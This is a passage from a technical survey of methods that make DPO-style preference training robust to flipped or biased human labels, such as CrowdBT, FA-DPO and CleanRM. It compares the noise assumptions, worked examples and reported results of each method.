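Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to give high weight to wrong labels. They report no sign of this and note that they started from instruction-tuned models with good preferences. That protects DPO less than it seems to, because every DPO margin is zero at the start, whatever the model's preferences. The weight w therefore begins at 1 − ε for every pair, and how it then changes depends on what the model learns from the first batches. A good starting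 model matters more for losses such as SimPO, which have no reference model and so start with non-zero margins.

Cho and colleagues address the problem more directly, using a warm-up to delay corrections and a confidence rule to allow them only when one of the three weights dominates. The first 20% of training accounts for 1.9% of the total correction. Removing both the warm-up and the confidence rule lowered the average win rate with Qwen2.5-1.5B from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly worse than plain DPO. The confidence rule may matter more, since a Qwen2.5-7B run with the rule but no warm-up still scored 57.9%.

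They also reversed 20% of the labels and measured how well PLC-DPO identified them. The average reverse weight was 0.473 on the flipped pairs and 0.197 on the others. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher reverse weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left this almost unchanged, which is some evidence against early mistakes compounding. But there were four times as many unflipped pairs, so they received about 62% of the total reverse weight.

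Some of those labels were probably already wrong. On clean UltraFeedback data, a separate Skywork reward model scored the rejected response higher in 22.9% of pairs, and PLC-DPO tended to give high reverse weights to the same pairs. The Skywork model was also the judge in the main experiments, so its agreement with PLC-DPO and the high win rates are not independent evidence. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and Qwen2.5-7B as the model, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 56.8% on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and ROPO's was 56.5%.

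R3M is less exposed to this circularity because it never gives a contradicted label less weight than the cap. At λ = 0.2 and q = 0.01, the net push in the example above is 0.16, about seven times what RE-PO gives. DPO-PRO avoids the circularity entirely because it takes its confidence in a label from outside votes and uses the model only to choose the direction of its adjustment, which goes against the model's preference.

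The consistency test of Qu and colleagues can detect a preference that changes when the prompt is reworded, but a model that always prefers the longer answer passes it perfectly. Cho and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their margins can mislead when the trained model and the reference model share a systematic error. Detecting such errors requires information from outside the training labels, such as the small trusted set used in earlier two-level methods. Qu and colleagues dropped that set because it is costly to build.

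## Flip rates that depend on the annotator or the pair

A single flip rate doesn't account for differences in how careful annotators are or how hard comparisons are. Some losses instead use a separate rate for each annotator or pair, but estimating these rates often takes more information than a list of preference pairs contains.

### CrowdBT: one rate per annotator

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, wanted to rank items such as documents from comparisons by crowd workers of uneven quality. Their model, CrowdBT, gives each item i a score s_i and each annotator k a reliability, which is the probability that the annotator reports the true preference. With ε_k as one minus the reliability, the probability that annotator k prefers item i to item j is

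P_k(i preferred to j) = (1 − ε_k)σ(s_i − s_j) + ε_kσ(s_j − s_i)

CrowdBT uses the mixture likelihood with a separate flip rate for each annotator. It fits the scores and flip rates that make all the recorded labels most probable, alternating between updating the scores with the rates fixed and the rates with the scores fixed. An annotator whose choices often contradict the ranking that fits everyone else's labels gets a high flip rate.

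Suppose annotator A is right 95% of the time and annotator B 60% of the time. They compare two responses, and A prefers the first while B prefers the second. If the first is better, the probability of these labels is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. If the second is better, it is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. With no other information about the pair, the chance that A is right is 0.38/0.41, or 93%.

A majority vote would be tied here, and under the ordinary loss the two labels cancel at a margin of zero. Under CrowdBT, A's label has a gradient weight of 0.45 at that margin and B's has 0.10. In log-odds, A's vote counts for log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and B's for log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, so it takes eight independent annotators like B to outvote one like A.

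An annotator might be right only 5% of the time, perhaps because they misread the instructions and mark the worse response. Their vote has a weight of −2.94, so their choice of the second response is as much evidence for the first as A's choice of the first. CrowdBT in effect reverses their labels. A quality check on accuracy would remove this annotator and lose that evidence. By the earlier measure of how many labels it takes to detect a preference, one of their labels carries about 20 times as much information as one of B's. Only an annotator who is right exactly half the time contributes nothing, and CrowdBT gives that annotator's labels zero weight.

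### Why CrowdBT sometimes needs trusted pairs

Reversing every score and replacing every ε_k with 1 − ε_k leaves all the probabilities in CrowdBT unchanged. A mostly reliable crowd therefore fits the labels exactly as well as a mostly unreliable one with the opposite ranking. To choose between them, Chen and colleagues either initially assume that every annotator is perfect or first measure each annotator's accuracy on a few gold pairs, whose correct answers they know.

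They compared the two starting points in a simulation with 100 items, 100 annotators and 400 pairs, each with ten labels. The scores are the share of item pairs that each method put in the right order:

| Average reliability | Plain Bradley-Terry | CrowdBT, perfect start | CrowdBT, five gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.67 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.50 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
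| 0.33 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.17 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

At an average reliability of 0.33, the two versions of CrowdBT produced nearly opposite rankings, and five gold pairs were enough to identify the correct one. The good result at 0.50 without gold pairs was probably partly luck, since the plain Bradley-Terry ranking that CrowdBT starts from was only slightly better than chance.

The gain on real data was smaller. For 12,728 judgements by 624 people about which of two texts was harder to read, CrowdBT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, against 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, instead of using every label, gave 66.9%. These annotators were fairly good, so there was little to correct. CrowdBT rated about half of them as perfect, but this may overstate their accuracy, because the annotators averaged only 20 judgements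 each and someone who is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

### Unreliable, biased or different

*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) criticises CrowdBT for being unable to detect biased workers or learn from their answers. CrowdBT's single reliability number per annotator can't describe someone who always picks the longer response. If the longer response is better 60% of the time, CrowdBT assigns this person roughly the same reliability as someone who errs at random on 40% of pairs, even though this person's errors are entirely predictable.

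An alternative is to multiply the reward difference by a number specific to each annotator, so that P_k = σ(β_k(r_a − r_b)). (This β_k is unrelated to the β in DPO.) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes these multipliers, called rationality parameters, as a common way to model differences between annotators. Under this model even a careless annotator rarely gets an obvious comparison wrong, whereas CrowdBT assumes an annotator's flip rate is the same on every pair. Scaling therefore suits people who struggle with fine distinctions, while CrowdBT suits people who click the wrong button. Chen and colleagues object that a related model, which gives each annotator a variance, can't separate random labels from reliably wrong ones. Both approaches remain in use. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026)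 includes CrowdBT among its baselines, alongside models that scale each annotator's noise.

The review argues that the main difficulty is deciding what to estimate. Suppose 70% of annotators always want the detailed answer and 30% always want the short one. CrowdBT can fit these labels perfectly by giving the majority a reliability of 1 and the minority a reliability of 0. It then counts the minority's votes for short answers as further evidence for detailed ones, which is worse for the minority than having their labels removed. In a real dataset, the two groups would agree on many other pairs, so the estimates would be less extreme. CrowdBT would still treat a difference in taste as error.

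### Annotator reliability in language-model training

RE-PO, the method from the previous section that weights labels by their posterior probability of being correct, extends CrowdBT to language models. Cao and colleagues replace CrowdBT's difference between item scores with the language model's margin, and set each annotator's reliability to the average posterior probability that their labels are correct.

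The updates can identify an annotator who is reliably wrong. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of an annotator's labels, and the annotator's estimated reliability starts at 0.9. Repeated full-step updates lower the estimate to 0.5, then 0.1, then 0.01. Once it falls below one half, the annotator's labels push the model towards the opposite response. But because DPO starts with every margin at zero, the estimates don't move until the model has learned some preferences from the labels as they are.

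Cao and colleagues report clear gains on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators. This experiment tests annotator-specific flip rates more directly than their main experiments, which used one shared rate.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's reliability before training instead. Its method, RGPO, estimates a three-by-three table for each annotator, with the probability of reporting "first", "second" or "tie" for each possible true answer, so it can detect an annotator who overuses ties. The estimation uses only the votes, so it needs several annotators to label the same pairs. RGPO then picks the most probable answer for each pair, drops the pairs where that answer is a tie, and trains with a DPO loss that gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

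That weight is less sensible than the estimate of the answer. It depends on each side's share of the total reliability. In the two-annotator example, the share for A's choice is 0.95/1.55, or 61%. This gives a consistency of 0.04 on RGPO's scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (unanimity), although the chance that A is right is 93%. The harm is limited because even an evenly split pair keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

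### FA-DPO: one rate per pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate depend on the pair. They treat labelling as two stages. A person first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and something external, such as a distraction, then reverses the label with probability ε_x, where x stands for the prompt and both responses. Their loss, FA-DPO, is the mixture likelihood with this rate:

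FA-DPO loss = −log[(1 − ε_x)σ(z) + ε_xσ(−z)]

At a margin of zero, a label with ε_x = 0.05 has a gradient weight of 0.45, and one with ε_x = 0.45 has a weight of 0.05. If ε_x is above one half, the weight is negative and the loss trains the model against the recorded label.

A logistic regression predicts ε_x from six features of the pair: the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the model, and implicit DPO rewards. Xu and colleagues expect more mistakes on long or hard-to-read responses.

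None of the features changes when the two responses swap places, so the predicted flip rate can't depend on which response is better. FA-DPO therefore can't model an ordinary length bias, where annotators err mostly when the shorter response is better. It could learn that labels are less reliable when the lengths differ a lot, but it would then discount correct labels favoring short responses as much as wrong labels favoring long ones.

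Training starts with a warm-up of ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the flip model and the language model, both on the FA-DPO loss. The warm-up is necessary because the derivative of the predicted label probability with respect to ε_x is 1 − 2σ(z), which is zero when the margin z is zero. The flip model therefore gets no gradient until the language model's margins move away from zero. On HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogues, with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy on clean test pairs was 77–85% without the warm-up and 97–99% with it.

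### What the consistency theorem assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO with correct flip rates is consistent, meaning that with unlimited noisy data it has the same minimum as DPO on clean data. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly to the right parameters if the language model already predicts the true preferences. Neither theorem shows that the algorithm can learn the flip rates and the preferences together.

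The gap matters because a strong preference with many flips can produce the same labels for a pair as a weaker preference with few. To distinguish the two cases, FA-DPO has to rely on the restricted form of the flip model and on what the language model learns from other pairs.

### FA-DPO's results

Xu and colleagues created their own flips. They set up a random logistic model on the same kinds of features, adjusted it to reach a chosen flip share, and reversed every label to which it gave a flip probability of at least 0.8. The table gives the accuracy of Pythia-1B, a small open model, on clean test pairs:

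| Accuracy (%) | UltraFeedback, no flips | 20% | 40% | HH-Golden, no flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 58.6 |
| cDPO | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 99.2 | 82.5 | 60.9 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 | 96.8 | 87.8 | 56.8 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 58.9 | 54.1 | 98.8 | 82.9 | 62.0 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 |

FA-DPO loses almost no accuracy on HH-Golden even with 40% of the labels flipped. Unlike random flips, these are a fixed function of the pair's features because of the threshold, so a model can learn the rule and undo them. DPO's accuracy on HH-Golden stays close to the share of unflipped labels, which suggests that DPO also learned the rule but reproduced the flips on the test pairs.

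Xu and colleagues gave FA-DPO only the length features in these runs to imitate a realistic mismatch. But its predicted flip probabilities still correlated at 0.94 with the actual ones, so the mismatch was mild. The researchers also removed UltraFeedback pairs with close scores before adding flips, as Chowdhury and colleagues did in their film-review experiment.

The quality of generated text improved less consistently. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, FA-DPO's win rate over the starting model was 69.8%, against 67.3% for ROPO and 64.4% for DPO. The gap was much larger on HH-Golden, where the win rates were 78.6% for FA-DPO, 54.1% for rDPO and 26.9% for DPO. With Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, FA-DPO led the next-best method by 0.6 points at 20% flips and 12.4 points at 40%. Without added flips, the condition closest to ordinary use, FA-DPO and DPO were nearly equal on UltraFeedback, at 66.9%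 and 67.0%. FA-DPO is a strong choice when errors follow a simple rule that its features can express, but there is little evidence yet that natural errors follow such a rule.

### CleanRM: error rates from a few trusted labels

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that error rates that vary from case to case generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone, so they estimate these rates using a small set of trusted labels. Their data are single responses with a yes-or-no label, such as a like or a click, rather than pairs. Each response x has two error rates: μ(x), the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and ν(x), the chance that a bad response gets a good one.

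CleanRM works in two steps. A small network first predicts both rates for every response and uses them to convert each noisy label r, which is 0 or 1, into an estimate of the true one:

estimated label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, a good label becomes 1.29 and a bad one −0.14. Neither value is a valid label by itself, but they average out to the true label. The network then adjusts its rates until the noisy responses with their estimated labels resemble the trusted responses with theirs. Optimal transport measures this resemblance by matching the two sets so that matched responses differ as little as possible overall, in both their labels and the model's internal representations of them.

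The second step trains the reward model on a corrected loss. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the losses for a good and a bad label, the corrected loss is [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀]/(1 − μ − ν) for a recorded good label and [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁]/(1 − μ − ν) for a recorded bad one. When μ and ν both equal ε, this is the rDPO correction.

Pan and colleagues reserved 5% of the labels in three datasets as trusted and corrupted the rest at rates that varied with the response. CleanRM explained more of the variance in clean test labels than 20 other noise-handling methods. The share it explained was 0.343 on HelpSteer (against 0.291 for the best competitor), 0.483 on UltraFeedback (0.470) and 0.803 on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.771). However, other methods had lower mean absolute error on all three datasets. The benefit of more trusted labels levelled off at about 60% of the reserved set, or 3% of the original data.

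Replacing the varying rates with a single one lowered the HelpSteer score from 0.343 to 0.100. That drop overstates the value of rates that vary by response, because the replacement also forced μ and ν to be equal. Replacing the corrected loss with the mixture likelihood lowered the score to 0.232, and the other two datasets showed smaller drops. This is some evidence for the rDPO type of correction over the mixture, at least where early stopping supplies the outside limit that rDPO needs.

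### What carries over to pairs

Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work, but the corrected loss applies to them directly. For a pair, μ becomes the probability of a wrong label when the first response is better, and ν the probability when the second is better. Letting μ and ν differ makes it possible to describe the length bias that FA-DPO's single rate cannot capture.

Suppose the first response is much longer, and annotators err 5% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when the shorter one is. With z as the first response's margin over the second, the corrected losses are

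- recorded label favours the longer response: 1.09ℓ(z) − 0.09ℓ(−z)
- recorded label favours the shorter response: 1.73ℓ(−z) − 0.73ℓ(z)

A label for the shorter response counts for more because annotators seldom choose it by mistake.

Estimating the two rates is harder to carry over. The matching step needs a measure of similarity between pairs that stays consistent when the responses swap places. The trusted pairs also have to include enough cases where the shorter response is better to estimate the 40% rate. If people split 60–40 on a comparison, a single trusted label for it is partly a matter of chance.

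### What the data must contain

| Method | Needs beyond ordinary preference pairs |
|---|---|
| CrowdBT | Annotator identities, items that recur across comparisons, and gold pairs if most annotators may be wrong |
| RE-PO with separate rates | Annotator identities and enough labels from each annotator |
| RGPO | Annotator identities and several annotators per pair |
| FA-DPO | Nothing, but its features must predict the errors |
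| CleanRM | A small set of trusted labels |

CrowdBT doesn't need two annotators to judge the same pair. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, 4,000 pairs had one label each, and the estimated reliabilities still correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. But there were only 100 items, so each appeared in about 80 comparisons. In language-model data, a response often appears in only one pair, so the model has to connect annotators by generalising across similar prompts.

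Public datasets often lack annotator identities and trusted labels. The UltraFeedback-based datasets on which Cao and colleagues ran their main experiments don't identify annotators, and the original UltraFeedback scores all come from GPT-4, so a model could estimate the reliability of only one annotator. MultiPref is an exception because it does identify its annotators. For trusted labels, both Xu and colleagues and Pan and colleagues used the datasets' original labels, which they treated as clean, and then added errors of their own. Their experiments therefore show how well the methods undo artificial errors, but not how well they find mistakes already in the data.

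## What each loss assumes about noise, and what happens when it is wrong

Every loss described so far relies on an assumption about how wrong labels arise. The fourth column of the table below applies when labels are unlimited and the model is flexible enough to fit them.

| Loss | Errors assumed | What to supply or tune | Recovered if true | Likely failure if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None beyond Bradley-Terry chance | Nothing | Preference probabilities | Margins shrink, and the model may memorise wrong labels |
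| cDPO | Random flips at one rate | ε | Order only | Margins close to zero if ε is large |
| Mixture likelihood | Random flips at one rate | ε | Preference probabilities | Exaggerated margins if ε is too high |
| rDPO | Random flips at one rate | ε | Preference probabilities | The same, with a strong push on every label |
| Sigmoid, ramp | Random flips at any rate below 50% | Nothing | Order only | Close calls become certainties |
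| ROPO's loss | Random flips at any rate below 50% | α | Order, with a little of the strength | As for sigmoid, slightly milder |
| Hölder-DPO | Flips that a correct model finds almost impossible | γ | Order | Correct labels on hard pairs lose their influence |
| Dr. DPO | Wrong labels are those the model finds unlikely | β′ | No exact guarantee | Early mistakes persist |
| DPO-PRO | Soft labels off by a limited amount | ρ and several votes per pair | The best worst case | Mild preferences disappear |
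| R3M | A few outliers | λ | Rewards, if outliers are a vanishing share | Exaggerated preferences |
| RE-PO | Random flips, at one rate or one per annotator | Starting ε and update speed | Probabilities and flip rates | Correct labels count as flips |
| CrowdBT | Random flips at one rate per annotator | Annotator identities | Scores and reliabilities | Minority tastes count as errors |
| FA-DPO | Flips that features of the pair predict | The features | Preference probabilities | Errors outside the features remain |
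| CleanRM | Error rates that vary by response | Trusted labels | Clean labels on average | Errors missing from the trusted set remain |

### Assuming the wrong flip rate

Recall that when a share p′ of the recorded labels favours the first response, rDPO settles at

σ(z) = (p′ − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The mixture likelihood has the same target as long as it lies between 0 and 1. For cDPO the target is ε + (1 − 2ε)p′. Take a true preference of p = 0.9 and an actual flip rate of η = 0.1, so that p′ = 0.82:

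| Assumed ε | rDPO and mixture target | Margin | cDPO target | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.78 | 0.79 | 1.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| 0.15 | 0.96 | 3.11 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | 1.03 | unlimited | 0.69 | 0.81 |

For rDPO, overestimating ε distorts the margin more than underestimating it. An ε that is 0.05 too low takes 0.42 off the correct margin, while one that is 0.05 too high adds 0.91. At ε = 0.2 the target is 1.03, which no probability can reach, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The target exceeds 1 because a 20% rate of random flips would put at least 20% of the labels against the better response, and here only 18% go against it.

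Overestimating the flip rate distorts strong preferences most. If the true rate is η = 0.1 and the loss assumes ε = 0.2, the correction stretches every preference's distance from one half by a third. A 60–40 preference becomes 63–37, which hardly matters, but any preference above 87.5% gets an unlimited margin. A developer who took ε = 0.3 from a disagreement rate would do this to every preference above 75%. A low guess is therefore safer when the flip rate is uncertain.

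The mixture likelihood can overshoot in the same way, but more slowly. At ε = 0.2 and a margin of 5, the labels in the example still push the margin outwards with a net weight of 0.040 under rDPO and 0.0006 under the mixture. A training run of normal length would probably end long before the mixture's margins became extreme.

With cDPO the margin stays finite, but every increase in ε moves the target further from 0.9. The best setting on this measure is ε = 0, which is the ordinary DPO loss, so matching ε to the flip rate has no particular advantage.

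In an appendix, Liang and colleagues put the requirement more strictly. They state that rDPO tolerates noise only when ε exactly equals the flip rate, and cDPO only when ε = 0.5. For cDPO they consider a single pair whose first response is always better, and work out when random flips leave the best margin unchanged. This happens only at ε = 0.5, where the loss treats both responses alike and the best margin is zero whatever the labels. In other words, cDPO tolerates noise only at the setting where it learns nothing. (Their printed formula for cDPO swaps ε and 1 − ε, which would train the model towards the response labelled worse, but the result holds either way.)

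The test for rDPO is whether rDPO on noisy labels agrees with DPO on clean labels. Both tests concern exact probabilities. If only the order of the two responses matters, either loss works with any ε below one half, given plenty of labels and truly random flips.

### Where ε comes from

Many developers will use a conventional value for the noise rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 0.05 to 0.2 for most real annotation noise. If the actual rate is 0.1, assuming 0.05 makes the margin in the example above slightly too small, while assuming 0.2 makes it unlimited.

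Sweeping over several values of the flip rate ε on held-out data finds the one at which training works best, which is useful, but it does not estimate the actual flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues say they tune ε by cross-validation. On Anthropic's dialogues, they scored each value by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the labelled winner had the higher implicit reward. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, and with enough data that is the same response for every ε below one half.

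Choosing ε by the held-out rDPO loss would be worse. That loss is ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε), so a larger ε gives a lower loss for any model whose average held-out margin is positive, and the sweep would tend to select the largest value. Developers can compare the held-out mixture likelihood across values of ε because every version predicts the same recorded labels. However, several combinations of flip rate and margin may predict those labels equally well.

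If every preference is clear-cut and two people label each pair, they disagree on a share 2η(1 − η) of pairs, so η can be calculated from the disagreement rate. In the example, though, the preference is 90–10 before any flips, and two labellers disagree 30% of the time. Attributing all of that disagreement to flips would give an η of 0.18 instead of 0.1, and 0.18 is exactly the value at which rDPO's target reaches 1. More labels per pair give a more precise estimate of p′ but do not separate the effects of p and η.

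The flip rate η can't exceed the minority share of labels on the most one-sided pairs. If some comparisons are so obvious that everyone would agree after a careful look, the minority share on those pairs equals η. This assumes that people mislabel obvious pairs as often as difficult ones, which seems doubtful.

Asking the same person to label the same pair twice separates slips from differences between people. Someone with settled views who slips 10% of the time will contradict themselves on 18% of pairs. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that many people make up an answer on the spot, and for them self-contradiction is not a sign of a slip.

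The third option is for a developer to compare recorded labels with trusted ones on a clean subset. The subset needn't be large, since 512 pairs give a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points when the flip rate is 0.1. The quality of the trusted labels matters more. Qu and colleagues built a clean set of 512 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues for a rival method that needs one. Three language models judged the pairs, and the researchers reversed a label only if all three judged it wrong. If each model independently caught 80% of the wrong labels, all three would catch only 51% of them. About half the wrong labels would stay in the "clean" set, and a flip rate estimated from the reversals would be about half the true one.

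Even perfect trusted verdicts don't separate flipped labels from real disagreement, because minority labels on close pairs contradict the verdict without being mistakes. So clean subsets and repeated labels both give a direct estimate of η only on pairs where the answer is clear.

### Flips or ordinary Bradley-Terry chance

The same difficulty affects any attempt to learn the flip rate from ordinary preference data. Compare two explanations of a dataset. In the first, 10% of labels are flipped. In the second, nothing is flipped, but every reward difference is only 0.8 times as large, so people choose less consistently. The last column gives the approximate number of labels at which the two predictions would be two standard errors apart, supposing that the reward differences were known:

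| Reward difference | Share for the better response, 10% flips | Share, no flips and smaller scale | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.690 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 0.832 | 840 |
| 3 | 0.862 | 0.917 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.895 | 0.982 | 50 |

For close pairs, the predicted share depends almost entirely on the product of 1 − 2ε and the reward scale, which is 0.8 under both explanations, so only pairs with a clear preference can distinguish them. As the preference gets clearer, agreement levels off at 90% with label flips but approaches 100% under the plain Bradley-Terry model.

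The Bradley-Terry model does not fix the scale of the rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models, shows a related ambiguity: choices depend on the reward weights divided by a temperature, so doubling both changes nothing, and the paper has to constrain the weights to add up to 1. Reward models and DPO usually impose no such constraint on their margins. In real data, the reward differences are also unknown. If the model could choose a separate margin for every pair, any noise rate ε up to the smallest minority share would fit equally well.

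As the first section showed, flips leave margins that no longer add up along a chain of comparisons. A smaller reward scale cannot explain this, so chains can distinguish the two, but they require several responses to the same prompt. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a statistical review, accordingly defines identifiability relative to the graph of comparisons and notes that identifiability is subtler for mixtures of Bradley–Terry models. The flip model is such a mixture, in which a share 1 − ε of labels follows the rewards and a share ε follows the same rewards with their signs reversed. If all responses are equally good, the two parts coincide and no amount of data reveals ε.

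Common datasets are poorly suited to this test. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, but the binarised version that Liang and colleagues and many others use keeps only two, so each prompt has one comparison and no chain. Any information about ε then has to come from how the model generalises across prompts, so it depends on the model generalising correctly.

If no set of scores fits the preferences exactly, that also does not prove that labels were flipped. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the same pattern arises when people examine some pairs more carefully than others. In Chatbot Arena, human votes on pairs of language models contain cycles too large for sampling noise to explain, so no single score per model fits them exactly. Random flips and uneven attention could both contribute to this.

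Fujisawa and colleagues can use Hölder-DPO to estimate the share of flipped labels without clean data only because they assume that a correct model gives those labels almost no probability. The estimate is therefore trustworthy only where most preferences are strong.

Response times may be a better source, since people tend to hesitate over close calls. In a dataset of perceptual judgements, Xing found that response times carried information about the size of a difference that single labels lacked. In the same data, how sharply choices responded to a difference varied sixfold between people, which is a reason not to assume one reward scale for everyone. It is unclear whether response times would be as informative for long chatbot answers, because reading speed and answer length also affect them.

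### Pairs on which people are evenly split

If half of all people prefer each response, neither label is a flip. Random flips have no effect on such a pair, because p′ is one half at every flip rate. With unlimited labels, the ordinary loss, cDPO, the mixture and rDPO all correctly give a margin of zero. The average sigmoid loss is the same at every margin, so minimizing it does not favor zero over any other value.

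With few labels, the corrections do harm by exaggerating chance majorities. If people are evenly split between two responses, ten of them will divide five–five only about a quarter of the time. Suppose six choose the first response. The ordinary loss gives that response a probability of 0.60, rDPO and the mixture at ε = 0.2 give it 0.67, and the sigmoid loss gives it 1. If eight choose it, rDPO and the mixture also give it 1. A split of eight to two or wider, in either direction, happens 11% of the time.

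A model that has drifted to 90% certainty on such a pair also returns slowly or not at all. New labels, split evenly between the two responses, pull it back with a net weight of 0.40 under the ordinary loss, 0.07 under the mixture with ε = 0.2, and zero under the sigmoid loss. The mixture's pull is weak because it treats each label for the response the model favours less as a probable flip, even though the label is valid.

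Divided pairs appear to be common in real data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the disagreements in human-labelled preference datasets into ten categories. Most came from factors such as underspecified tasks or response style. For instance, if a request doesn't say how long the answer should be, two people can have good reasons for opposite choices. The paper also finds that standard Bradley-Terry reward models fail to account for this divergence. These results count against treating disagreement as random error, though they don't give a flip rate.

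Labels can split evenly because the two responses are close in value or because annotators miss the difference between them, and Xing distinguishes these cases. For example, a fluent answer with a subtle falsehood may get half the votes because half the voters don't notice the falsehood. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a label equal a default tendency plus the product of the true reward difference and the attention people give it. When attention is low, the labels approach 50–50 no matter how large the difference is. Halving the attention quadruples the number of labels needed to find the better response, and at zero attention no number of labels is enough.

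Two responses that are about equally good can get the same labels as two where one is much better but annotators can't see the difference. No loss that uses only those labels can distinguish the two cases. A margin of zero is right in the first case but badly wrong in the second, where the remedy is to help annotators see the difference, for example by giving them more time or a fact-check.

### Errors that follow a pattern

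The annotators from the previous section systematically favour longer responses. They err 5% of the time when the longer response is better and 40% of the time when the shorter one is. If longer and shorter responses are better equally often, every pair has a clear right answer, and the model can distinguish responses by length but not yet by quality, then longer responses win 67.5% of the labels although they are better in only 50% of pairs.

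The average error rate is 22.5%, so a developer who measured it perfectly would set ε = 0.225. The probability that the model gives to the longer response then becomes:

| Loss | Learned probability that the longer response is better |
|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.60 |
| Ordinary | 0.675 |
| Mixture, rDPO | 0.82 |
| Sigmoid | 1 |
| Correct value | 0.50 |

The mixture and rDPO increase the bias toward longer responses because they treat some labels that prefer the shorter response as flipped and reverse them. cDPO reduces the bias, but only because it weakens every preference, good or bad.

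The posterior weights are also wrong. With the mixture's predictions, a label for the shorter response has an estimated 43% chance of being correct and a label for the longer response has 94%, but the actual figures are 92% and 70%. RE-PO would therefore give less weight to the more reliable labels, and the model would learn less about quality from correct labels for short answers. A model whose predictions already tracked quality would do better, because 60% of labels still favour the shorter response when it is better. It would lose that advantage if annotators chose the longer response in more than half of those cases.

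Checking the model's fit may not reveal annotators' bias towards a format. Xing proves that when annotators add a fixed bonus for a format and give every pair equal attention, their choices fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The fitted reward is the true reward times a constant, plus the bonus. Margins add up along every chain of comparisons, and the model also fits held-out labels from the same annotators.

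Even when most labels on every pair are right, uneven errors can reverse a ranking. In Xing's three-response example, A is better than B, B is better than C, and the better response wins most comparisons on every pair. But people distinguish B from C ten times as sharply as they distinguish A from C. The Bradley-Terry model fits all three margins at once and puts B above A. So an error rate below one half on each pair guarantees the right order only if the errors are uniform or the model can fit each pair separately.

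Fixed-rate corrections helped little when Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to features of each pair. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO was less accurate than ordinary DPO in three of four comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, DPO scored 65.0%, cDPO 65.7%, rDPO 64.0% and ROPO 66.6%. With 10% flipped, rDPO helped the smaller Pythia-1B, raising its accuracy from 61.8% to 65.9% on UltraFeedback and from 93.5% to 96.7% on HH-Golden. The flipping rule ignored which response was longer, so these runs did not test an ordinary length bias.

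The evidence for real datasets is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found that response style is a frequent source of disagreement, and Xing cites earlier work in which reward models learned to prefer longer responses. These findings make systematic error likely, but neither shows how many labels in a given dataset are wrong because of it.

### What an outside signal can add

A developer who suspects a length bias needs labels that don't share it, though a modest number can reveal a large bias. With 100 carefully checked pairs in which the shorter response is better and 100 in which the longer is better, estimates of the 40% and 5% error rates would have standard errors of about 5 and 2 percentage points. The developer could then use a separate error rate for each case, which CleanRM's corrected loss allows. But the sample has to cover the suspected pattern, and 200 pairs chosen for length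 may reveal very little about an annotator's bias toward confident or flattering answers.

Checking labels with another model is cheaper and can help. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed every label that differed from a model's, which was 25% of Anthropic's dialogues and 20% of a set of Reddit summaries. Training DPO on the changed labels instead of the originals raised its win rate over the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% on the dialogues and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. *RLTHF* concludes that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. The first gain supports this, but the second is small enough to be chance.

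A higher win rate is weaker evidence when models both correct the labels and judge the outputs. If the correcting model and the judge both favour long answers, reversing labels to prefer longer answers raises the score whether or not people would prefer the result. Having people check a sample of the reversed pairs would settle this, if they have enough time and information to notice what the first annotators missed.

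## Filtering before training: what it removes and what it costs

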